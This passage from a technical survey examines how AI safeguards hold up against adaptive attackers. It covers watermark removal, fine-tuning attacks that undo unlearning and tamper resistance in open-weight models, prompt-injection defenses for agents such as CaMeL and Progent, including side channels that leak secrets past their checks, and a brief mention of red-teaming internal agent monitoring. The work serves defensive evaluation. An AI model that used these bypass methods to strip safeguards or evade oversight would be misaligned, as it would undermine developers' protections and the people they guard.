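where NumBlocks counts the blocks of a response that some passage in the final text approximates. The definition leaves open what counts as approximating a block. For an existing watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, they proved the guarantee with $k=1$, but "approximates" then means an exact copy.

The guarantee therefore holds even if the user deletes, reorders and adds text, and chooses each prompt after reading earlier answers, as long as one whole block survives word for word. If the responses contain ten blocks, the guarantee still holds when the user completely rewrites nine of them, but not when the user changes one word in each of the ten. The detector might still find the watermark in that second case, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The proof also assumes that the attacker can query the model but not the detector.

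Their method can also trace text to an individual user, even when several users combine their outputs. It identifies at least one of those users, and the probability that it identifies an innocent user is negligible. Tracing requires more text. The number of blocks needed grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders but only logarithmically with the total number of users, so going from a million users to a billion increases it by about half.

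Later work also covers altered copies. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) studies error-correcting codes whose output looks random, which a provider can use to steer a model's choices. It proves that one such code, by Christ and Gunn, still works when the attacker chooses errors after seeing earlier outputs, as Cohen and colleagues had conjectured. According to *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026), codes built this way can tolerate any fixed rate of flipped bits below a quarter, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption. Deleting a word also shifts everything after it, so a text watermark needs codes that withstand such edits. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) constructs codes that do, under a different assumption.

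These guarantees don't contradict *Watermarks in the Sand*, because that attacker keeps making changes until they exceed any such limit.

### When most people leave the mark in

A weak watermark can still catch people who don't try to remove it. Suppose students submit 10,000 watermarked essays, and 5% of them use a paraphraser that evades detection 97% of the time. If the detector catches 98.4% of unaltered essays, as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, it will catch about 94% of all the essays but only about 3% of the paraphrased ones. The overall rate matters most to a university that wants to know how common AI use is, or to a developer who wants to keep AI-generated text out of training data, where people are rarely trying to evade detection. An election authority worried about a propaganda campaign needs to know the rate for paraphrased text.

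The share of people who remove watermarks may also grow, since one person can build a tool that others can use. Diaa and colleagues have published their trained paraphrasers, so later users don't need to understand watermarks or spend the $10.

A green-list detector with a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 30 of a million human-written texts, so a positive result is strong evidence unless someone had a reason to forge the watermark. A negative result is weak evidence even if nobody has tampered with the content. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) notes that some commercial image generators don't add a watermark, and that open-weight image generators don't add one when people run them on their own computers.

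## Unlearning and tamper-resistant open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model, so an attacker has the model itself, whereas someone removing a watermark has only a model's output. The attacker can retrain the model, alter its internal states and test the result as often as they like. The developer can't monitor, update or recall downloaded copies, so any protection has to be in the parameters before release.

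Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, because a few steps of *fine-tuning* (further training, often on a small set of examples) can undo it. Researchers have therefore tried *unlearning*, which trains a model to lose specified knowledge so that a jailbreak can't elicit it. They have also tried to make models *tamper-resistant* by training them so that later fine-tuning doesn't restore the knowledge or remove the refusals.

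### RMU and hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, WMDP, and an unlearning method, RMU. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The questions are fairly harmless in themselves, but a model that can answer them is more likely to know dangerous things too. RMU fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text produces noise in its internal states, while other text produces the usual states.

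*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the original claim that RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP to about the 25% expected from guessing, and that neither GCG nor probes of the model's internal states recovered the hazardous knowledge. But RMU's designers found that fine-tuning on the hazardous texts could restore this knowledge, and their threat model covered only black-box attackers.

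An attacker who fine-tunes a model on virology papers may simply be teaching it virology again. To test whether unlearning had removed the knowledge, Łucki and colleagues mostly used attacks that add little or no relevant information. They compared the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with a version they trained to refuse questions on the same topics. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

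| Attack | RMU | Refusal training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.9% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the model's intermediate layers | 31.8% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples unrelated to the hazardous topics | 61.6% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the hazardous topics | 62.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing certain directions from the internal states | 64.7% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 49.0% |
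| Deleting a small share of the parameters | 54.0% | 50.4% |

Ten unrelated examples restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, so the model must have kept most of the knowledge. RMU did better than refusal training at keeping answers out of the intermediate layers, but worse against every other attack.

The prefix attack is a modified version of GCG. RMU's noise disrupted the standard search, much as gradient masking did in image classifiers, so Łucki and colleagues instead searched for text that would keep the model from detecting the hazardous topic. They developed prefixes that worked across the test using only six questions.

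These attacks rely on white-box access, which RMU's threat model excluded. Multiple-choice scores may also overstate how much an attacker gains. With some prefixes, the model could converse normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

Human testers got past RMU with black-box access too. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), researchers at Scale AI had experienced red-teamers attack four defenses through an ordinary chat window. The testers recovered biosecurity knowledge from an RMU model and succeeded much more often overall than automated attacks did. The researchers' collection of successful jailbreaks has 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of about 5.4 per conversation, while most tests of such defenses had allowed only one prompt.

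### TAR and RepNoise

RepNoise and TAR, both from 2024, were attempts to make protection survive fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers toward random noise at every layer. TAR, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced, starts in a similar way and then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimize

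$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \beta\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack. The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if that model is still uncertain about hazardous text, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model before the attack still handles other text well. As in adversarial training for image classifiers, the defender keeps attacking the current model. But each attack on TAR is a training run with many possible settings, and the defender can sample only some of those settings.

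The TAR paper claimed that the method resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests with 28 attackers. The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the models both teams had released in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They stayed within the original threat models, which covered only fine-tuning, but made small changes to the tests.

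| Change | TAR | RepNoise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the attack with five random orderings of the data | Best run above 60% on WMDP biology in all three settings; designers reported no recovery in two and about 45% in the other | Best run about as harmful as the undefended model at two of three learning rates |
| Use standard training software | Attacks generally more reliable | Consistently as harmful as the undefended model |
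| Change the learning rate more gradually | Recovered most of the lost accuracy every time | n/a |
| Fine-tune on unrelated data | Recovered most of the lost accuracy | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers |
| Ask the questions in a chat format, with no fine-tuning | First version rose from about 25% to over 45% | n/a |

The designers' code fed the examples to the model in the same order every time, so repeating an attack gave the same result. A real attacker can run the attack five times with the examples in different orders and keep the most harmful model. The attacker needs a slightly larger budget but no knowledge of the defense.

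The change in learning rate came from studying how TAR worked. Qi and colleagues noticed that the first few steps of fine-tuning produced very large gradients, which seemed to destabilize the model and ruin the rest of the run. Taking smaller steps at the start avoided the problem. TAR had made fine-tuning unstable under some settings, but the model still contained knowledge that fine-tuning could recover.

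The TAR paper had found that LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, largely broke its defense. But only two of the paper's 28 attacks used LoRA, and its main table reported the average over all 28. If the two LoRA attacks had reached 60% accuracy and the other 26 had stayed at 25%, the average would have been 27.5%.

TAR's second version fixed the weakness to chat formatting but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that both methods may still require more effort from an attacker in some cases.

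### Later tests of tamper resistance

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful, as long as the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. Without this limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but has little general knowledge left. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general-knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

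Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. The most effective attack raised every model's score above 0.74. With TAR, the worst score was 0.12 lower than for the same model without it. But before any attack, the TAR model got only 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a loss of usefulness. Another experiment shows how a weak test can mislead. They tuned a defense called Booster against a short attack in which only 2% of the data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, the score after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score after a full-strength attack was still at least 0.82.

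They also cite a review that found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best figure from independent red-teaming is several hundred.

Some attacks on open-weight models don't require fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that safeguards against fine-tuning are vulnerable to attackers who suppress the internal pattern behind refusals or supply the opening words of the model's answer. Attackers are likely to try these methods first because they take little effort. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test of an open-weight model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of such models had rigorously tested them with the safeguards removed.

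### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep hazardous texts out of the training data, so the model never learns their contents. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

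The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. An attacker had to supply that knowledge because the models had never learned it.

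An attacker can give a filtered model the missing knowledge without any training by putting a relevant document in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with access to the abstract. They point out that someone who already has the right document may gain little from the model. Such an attacker could still benefit from a model that can explain the document or help carry out the work.

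Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for behavior such as writing toxic text, which a model can learn from many sources. Adding false biology documents to the filtered models' training data failed to strengthen them and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

Ten thousand steps don't take much compute. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that one of O'Brien and colleagues' full attack runs costs about $50, if the attacker already has the data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the larger obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But they don't know how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

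The team that built the filtered models also ran these attacks, and Hossain and colleagues did not focus on safeguards of this kind. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that pushed a model away from predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. The model had 1 billion parameters, and TAR's record is a good reason to wait for outside tests with other fine-tuning settings.

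Filtering looks weaker for models trained on biological sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studied Evo 2, whose developers had excluded some hazardous data from training. Even without fine-tuning, a simple probe on its internal states could predict virulence and the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained without filtering. Excluding data on a topic doesn't guarantee that it removes the knowledge if the model can learn much of it from the remaining data.

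### Deletion requests made after seeing the model

In privacy research, "unlearning" usually means removing one person's data from a trained model at their request. Retraining from scratch would do this but is expensive, so researchers look for quicker methods with nearly the same result. For a small $\alpha$ and $\beta$, any set $E$ of possible models should satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{updated model} \in E] \le e^{\alpha}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in E] + \beta,$$

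except for unlikely sequences of requests, which have a total probability of at most $\gamma$.

Gupta, Jung and colleagues showed in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) that a method can meet this standard perfectly when deletion requests are fixed in advance, but fail when people choose what to delete after seeing the model. Such requests could easily arise in practice. For example, if researchers publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, those people may ask the company to delete their records.

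The unlearning method SISA randomly divides the data into shards, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by voting. To delete a record, it retrains only the models whose shards contained that record. If the deletion requests are fixed in advance, the remaining data is still randomly divided, just as it would be after full retraining.

Gupta and colleagues' counterexample has three shards and two copies of every record. Each model memorizes the labels in its own shard and gives a dummy answer for everything else. The vote is therefore correct only if a record's two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. Suppose there are 300 pairs and people delete the roughly 200 that the system labels correctly. Both copies of each remaining record are in the same shard, so the updated system gets all 100 wrong. Full retraining would divide the data again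 and get about 67 right. In this example, the guarantee fails for every $\alpha$ if $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are below 1/4.

As with streaming algorithms, the published answers had revealed random choices that the proof assumed were independent of later inputs. The repair also uses differential privacy. The company adds noise to the vote so that its predictions reveal little about how it divided the data. Requests based on those predictions then depend only slightly on the division, so the guarantee for fixed requests still holds with somewhat larger $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Each prediction still reveals a little about the division, so after a certain number the company has to retrain everything with a new random one.

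Gupta and colleagues say that their theorem's constants are too large to be useful in most realistic settings. In experiments on three image datasets, they published the models trained on each shard and guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it. They then deleted records from half of the shards, and the result was detectably different from full retraining. Adding modest noise during training stopped this attack and reduced accuracy slightly, even though the noise was too weak for the theorem to apply. They did not design a new attack for the noisy version, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

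*Forget Unlearning* (2022) explains that even full retraining may not protect a deleted record if other people's deletion requests depended on it. Suppose many users delete their data only if the first model reveals something about Alice, and Alice then deletes hers. After the company retrains without Alice's record, the set of remaining users still depends on what her record contained. Preventing this requires protecting the privacy of records while they are still in the dataset.

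An open-weight release can avoid adaptive deletion requests. In an example from *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a company collects requests, processes them together and only then publishes the model. Nobody can base a request on a model they haven't seen, so a guarantee for fixed requests is enough. But if the published model still reproduces someone's personal information, a later request can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

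## Limits on an agent's actions enforced outside the model

A developer who runs a model as part of an agent, instead of releasing its parameters, can limit what the agent can do even if attackers persuade the model. Ordinary code sits between the model and its tools, such as email or payments, and carries out only permitted actions. A planted instruction that fools the model then works only if the code also allows the action.

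### The comparison with SQL injection

Websites once had a similar problem with databases. If a program builds an SQL database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database treats as another command. Programmers solved this with *parameterized queries* rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious input. The program fixes the command first, and the database treats everything the visitor typed as data.

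Narisetty and colleagues explain that the same solution doesn't work inside a language model because ordinary language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates commands from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The separation therefore has to happen outside the model. The filters that Nasr and colleagues broke relied instead on recognizing bad input.

### One email under CaMeL and Progent

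Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize their 20 latest emails and post the summary to their own Slack account. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, would handle this with two models and an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, which works like this on the example:

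1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to read 20 emails, summarize them and post the summary to Slack.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the emails and returns a summary. The interpreter tags the summary with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against rules that someone wrote in advance.

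Only the second model reads the planted instruction. It may write a bad summary as a result, but the program has no step that forwards the inbox. The tags protect against a different attack. If the user had asked the agent to send a file to an address in one of the emails, an attacker could supply a false address without adding a step to the program. The interpreter can block the sending of the file because the address is tagged as coming from an untrusted source.

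*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) keeps the ordinary agent and checks each of its tool calls against a list of permitted actions. A language model writes the list from the user's request, and here it would permit reading 20 emails and posting to the user's Slack account. If the agent follows the planted instruction and tries to email out the contents of the inbox, Progent blocks the call because the list doesn't permit sending email, then tells the agent to continue with the task.

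Progent can also change the list partway through. In Shi and colleagues' version of the example, the user asks the agent to do whatever tasks are in a to-do email from Alice. The first list permits only a search for that email. Once the agent has read it, the language model proposes a longer list that includes reading the inbox and posting to Slack. A logic solver then checks whether the new list permits anything the old one didn't. If so, the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. If the planted instruction later leads the language model to propose letting the agent send email, that change needs approval too.

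CaMeL is less suited to this version of the task because the planning model has to write the program before anyone knows what Alice wants.

### The designers' results

With a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues approved every proposed change automatically in this test, to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% depends only on the language model rarely proposing to permit what the attacker wanted. The rate was 2.5% with the initial list fixed for the whole task, and 0% with a person reviewing the lists. Only 6% of changes needed approval.

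Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. The drop in task completion can be much larger in other settings. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's rule checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed.

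These headline figures come from static benchmarks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the defenses Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on them.

### Adaptive tests of Progent

The obvious target in Progent is the language model that updates the list. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, again with automatic approval. Two inserted a request to permit more tools, and the third used an automated search for effective injections. Shi and colleagues found only marginal increases in the success rate, which Narisetty and colleagues put at roughly 0.5% to 4.2% across the attacks.

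In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the list. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorized. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Type of task | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
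| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, probably because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better for each type of task, which would give an average success rate of 4.8%. The office tasks lower every average because the small model ignored the planted instructions there even without a defense.

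Narisetty and colleagues warn that they tested one weak model with one attack template, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. They didn't try a gradient attack or one that uses only actions already on the list. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 27% of its tasks with Progent and 45% without it, and it needed about 15 times as many model calls with Progent.

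### A broader adaptive test

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on five models. The defenses included CaMeL, Progent and two similar systems, DRIFT and ROPE. DRIFT plans a sequence of actions and uses a language model to judge departures from it. ROPE blocks a sensitive action if a detail such as the recipient came from untrusted content instead of the user.

The attacker in this study is a language model that writes six new injections for each target. After each one, it receives only the number of user tasks the injection hijacked. It has no information about which defense is in place. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 combinations of a user task and an attack. For comparison, it includes PIGuard, one of the filters Nasr and colleagues broke.

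| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and CaMeL both stopped every fixed attack, but only CaMeL stopped the adaptive ones. Rewording an injection can help it get past PIGuard, which filters for suspicious text, but CaMeL's rules don't depend on the wording. DRIFT was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than Progent or ROPE. Ma and colleagues attribute this to DRIFT's use of a language model to make judgments while the agent runs.

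Across the five models, attacks against CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time, and only on travel tasks. Two of AgentDojo's travel attacks only steer the agent toward a different legitimate hotel, which might explain some of these successes.

This is better evidence than a static benchmark, but the attacker was fairly limited. It had six attempts and no knowledge of the defense, and it had to write something new even when an existing attack worked better. To save money, Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT while those defenses ran a cheaper model than in the final test. A determined attacker who has read CaMeL's code would look for gaps in its rules instead of rewording emails.

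### A filter that checks for secrets

Code can also check what a model writes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports on more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations of a chatbot, one with no defense. The chatbot's instructions contained three secrets, including a database access code. An automated attacker tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and building on the messages that had worked best.

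Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Every defense the team tested alone, without this filter, eventually had a severe leak. Screening the user's messages lasted 39 rounds, and placing security rules at both ends of the instructions lasted 277. The second defense had leaked only minor fragments after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made it look much safer than it was.

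The filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Deep and colleagues scored leaks in nearly the same way as the filter detects them. A reply counted as a leak if it contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a long enough phrase from the instructions. The filter would have blocked almost any such reply, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. A reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter could pass the filter and still count as safe. The attacker used the same score to choose which messages to develop, so the score did not steer it towards leaks of this kind. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss encoded and reworded secrets. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

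The other defenses combined also worked fairly well without the filter. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and those leaks scored too low to contain a complete secret. Deep and colleagues' simplest advice is to keep secrets out of the model's instructions, so that the model has none to leak.

### Side channels

Even when the rules block every forbidden action, an attacker may still learn a secret from how the program behaves. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such *side channels* in their own system, and Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in how CaMeL tracks information.

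One of these leaks depends on a line of code that doesn't run. Suppose a program should not reveal whether a customer's bank balance is high. If the program tries to send an email only when the balance is high, CaMeL blocks it because the action depends on the secret. But the program can instead set a variable called "rich" to true, then set it to false in a branch that runs only when the balance is low. When the balance is high, the branch doesn't run, so CaMeL never marks the variable as dependent on the balance. The program can then send the email if the variable is still true, and CaMeL won't block it.

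The other leak comes from retries. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that starts again after a failure, and CaMeL doesn't track information through that loop. If the rules block an attempt only when some fact about a secret is true, each attempt reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. Fourteen answers are enough to recover a four-digit code. Linear sketches leak their secret matrix through repeated answers in much the same way. To use either leak in CaMeL, an attacker would still need the planning model to write a suitable program, and that model normally never reads untrusted text.

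A program can also reveal a secret by how many times it repeats an action. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a program requests a web page n times, where n is a secret number, and anyone with the page's access log can learn n by counting the requests. The paper suggests capping such loops or combining the requests into one. *Causality Laundering* (2026) adds that when the system denies an agent access to a file because of the file's permissions, the agent learns that the file exists and can pass this on.

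Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language for agents, with security proofs checked in Lean. In this language, secret data can affect public outputs only through whether the program finishes, and the programmer has to explicitly mark any decision to trust untrusted data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without its rule checks.

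### Misplaced trust and permitted actions

All these systems must separate trusted inputs from untrusted ones, and they usually treat whatever the user types as trusted. If someone tricks the user into pasting in text from a malicious web page, CaMeL's planning model will treat the attacker's instruction as part of the request. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, a similar system, also treats data as trusted if the developer forgot to label it.

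An attacker may not need a forbidden action either. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that the attacker had changed to name a different account. PIGuard did not flag the bill, and the agent paid the attacker. Progent could allow the same attack, because it checks the details of a payment without tracking where they came from. A rule that the account number must come from the user would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying a genuine bill. The system can ask the user to confirm each payment, though people who get many such requests tend to approve them without looking closely.

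Limits on actions also don't stop an agent from writing harmful text. A planted instruction can make the agent write a misleading summary, and the user may act on it. The CaMeL and Progent papers both exclude such attacks from what their systems are meant to prevent.

### Tasks the agent can't plan in advance

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so the benchmark may overstate how useful systems that plan ahead are in practice. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require this. It also includes helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

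CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models. Progent completed 3% to 25%, depending on the model, while undefended agents completed 10% to 60%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded either, but an agent that can't finish any task is easy to protect. Li and colleagues used only a fixed attack, so their results are better evidence of usefulness than of security.

Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attacker on the same tasks but left out CaMeL because it would have needed extensive new rules. With GPT-4o-mini on everyday tasks such as managing email and paying bills, Progent's strict limits left the agent able to complete only 5% of tasks when there was no attack, yet 31% of the fixed attacks and 28.5% of the adaptive ones still succeeded.

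ROPE did much better. Over all 60 tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 43% with ROPE and 47% without it, and only 2.9% of adaptive attacks against ROPE succeeded. But several of ROPE's designers also worked on *AutoDojo*, and the attacker in that test didn't know how ROPE works.

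## How often evaluations assume an oblivious attacker, and when that is justified

Reviewers have examined only a few kinds of defense to count how many evaluations include an adaptive attacker. These counts suggest that many evaluations leave one out, and that some of the rest test poorly against one. Leaving one out can be reasonable, depending on who is likely to attack, how much harm they could do and how easily others can reuse their work.

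### Counts for backdoor and self-driving defenses

A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that an attacker puts into a model, usually during training, and can switch on later. For example, an attacker might add a small yellow square to 1% of the photos in a public dataset and relabel those photos as speed-limit signs. A model trained on the dataset will classify ordinary photos correctly but almost anything with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. Some defenses look for the altered photos before or during training, but nearly 60% of defenses inspect or repair the finished model.

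Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 58% of the defenses considered an adaptive attacker: roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Only 48 of the papers were from security conferences, so the gap between the two fields would disappear if six fewer of those had considered such an attacker.

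An adaptive attacker who plants a backdoor has to plan ahead, because the backdoor is often in place before anyone inspects the model. But the attacker can read about a published defense and design a trigger that the defense will probably miss.

The 58% figure probably overstates how many papers tested such an attacker well. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know about the defense. That is hard to reconcile with 58% unless many papers considered an adaptive attacker without seriously testing one. The tests were often easy in other ways too. The five most commonly used attacks date from 2021 or earlier, and over 73% of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images.

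In another paper called *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving vehicles. Eight of them proposed defenses, and three of those eight included some kind of adaptive test. Sun and colleagues designed attacks around their defenses' assumption about how solid objects block a laser sensor's beams. Liu and colleagues' defense compared the laser sensor with a camera, so they attacked both at once. Nassi and colleagues only ran existing attacks against their defense, so a stricter reviewer might count two of the eight as adaptively tested.

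In 2019, Carlini and colleagues found about one paper re-evaluating defenses for every ten papers proposing them. One re-evaluation can cover many defenses, so the share that get a second test could be more than a tenth. The three re-evaluations of image classifiers between 2017 and 2020 covered 32 defenses. But the work is slow. When Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated the defenses from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

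Control evaluations treat the AI model itself as the adversary. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported that three weeks of testing with deep access had revealed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and watermarks

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for jailbreak, prompt-injection or watermark defenses. Researchers in these fields say good adaptive tests are uncommon, but they don't say how uncommon.

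Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most defenses against attacks like these no longer face strong adaptive tests. They cite eight papers that reuse a fixed set of prompts known to have worked on earlier models, and three that run an automated attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) names four defenses whose designers did not test them against adaptive attacks. According to Shi and colleagues, who worked on defending Google's Gemini, designers generally built and tested simple defenses such as spotlighting with fixed, handwritten injections in mind. These examples show that some evaluations assume an oblivious attacker, but they can't show how common this is.

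Researchers may increasingly expect adaptive evaluation. Derya and Sunar wrote in May 2026 that it had become "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". But the same change in image-classifier research didn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defenses in 2020, even though most of the papers proposing them had included an adaptive test.

Researchers have made similar complaints about watermarks for years. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that earlier studies had not considered adaptive attacks on watermarks that help a developer prove someone has copied a model. A survey of language-model watermarks, *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024), reported that researchers rarely used adaptive attacks to evaluate those either.

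*WARP* (2026) tested image watermarks against a common list of 34 attacks. Many watermarks that survived other edits failed when the image was rotated by something other than a right angle. Using the same attacks on every watermark makes them easier to compare, but an attacker will look for the weakness of one particular watermark.

### Why re-evaluations can't supply the missing rate

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites re-evaluations by Zhan and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues, and concludes that an attacker with enough access can systematically evade any defense that relies on a single mechanism. That may be true, but results from the 20 defenses that the two teams picked for testing can't establish it.

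Tramèr and colleagues didn't draw their thirteen image defenses at random. If they had, thirteen failures out of thirteen would have been strong evidence about the rest. With a share $p$ of all defenses breakable, the chance of drawing thirteen breakable ones would have been about $p^{13}$, which is below 5% unless $p$ is at least about 0.79. Other researchers who re-evaluate defenses may prefer ones that are well known, have public code or look weak.

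Re-evaluations measure how many of the chosen defenses fail under a proper adaptive attack, while a review like that of Abad and colleagues measures how many designers considered such an attack. A designer may skip the adaptive test and still have a good defense.

### What real attackers do

An evaluation doesn't have to assume a more capable attacker than the system will ever face. Carlini and colleagues say that a test of a spam detector whose model outsiders can't access should be very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. They add that people may have little financial reason to attack self-driving cars, though researchers often study such attacks.

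Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued more broadly for realism in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they worked with people from industry and could not identify an attacker who used gradients in a real attack.

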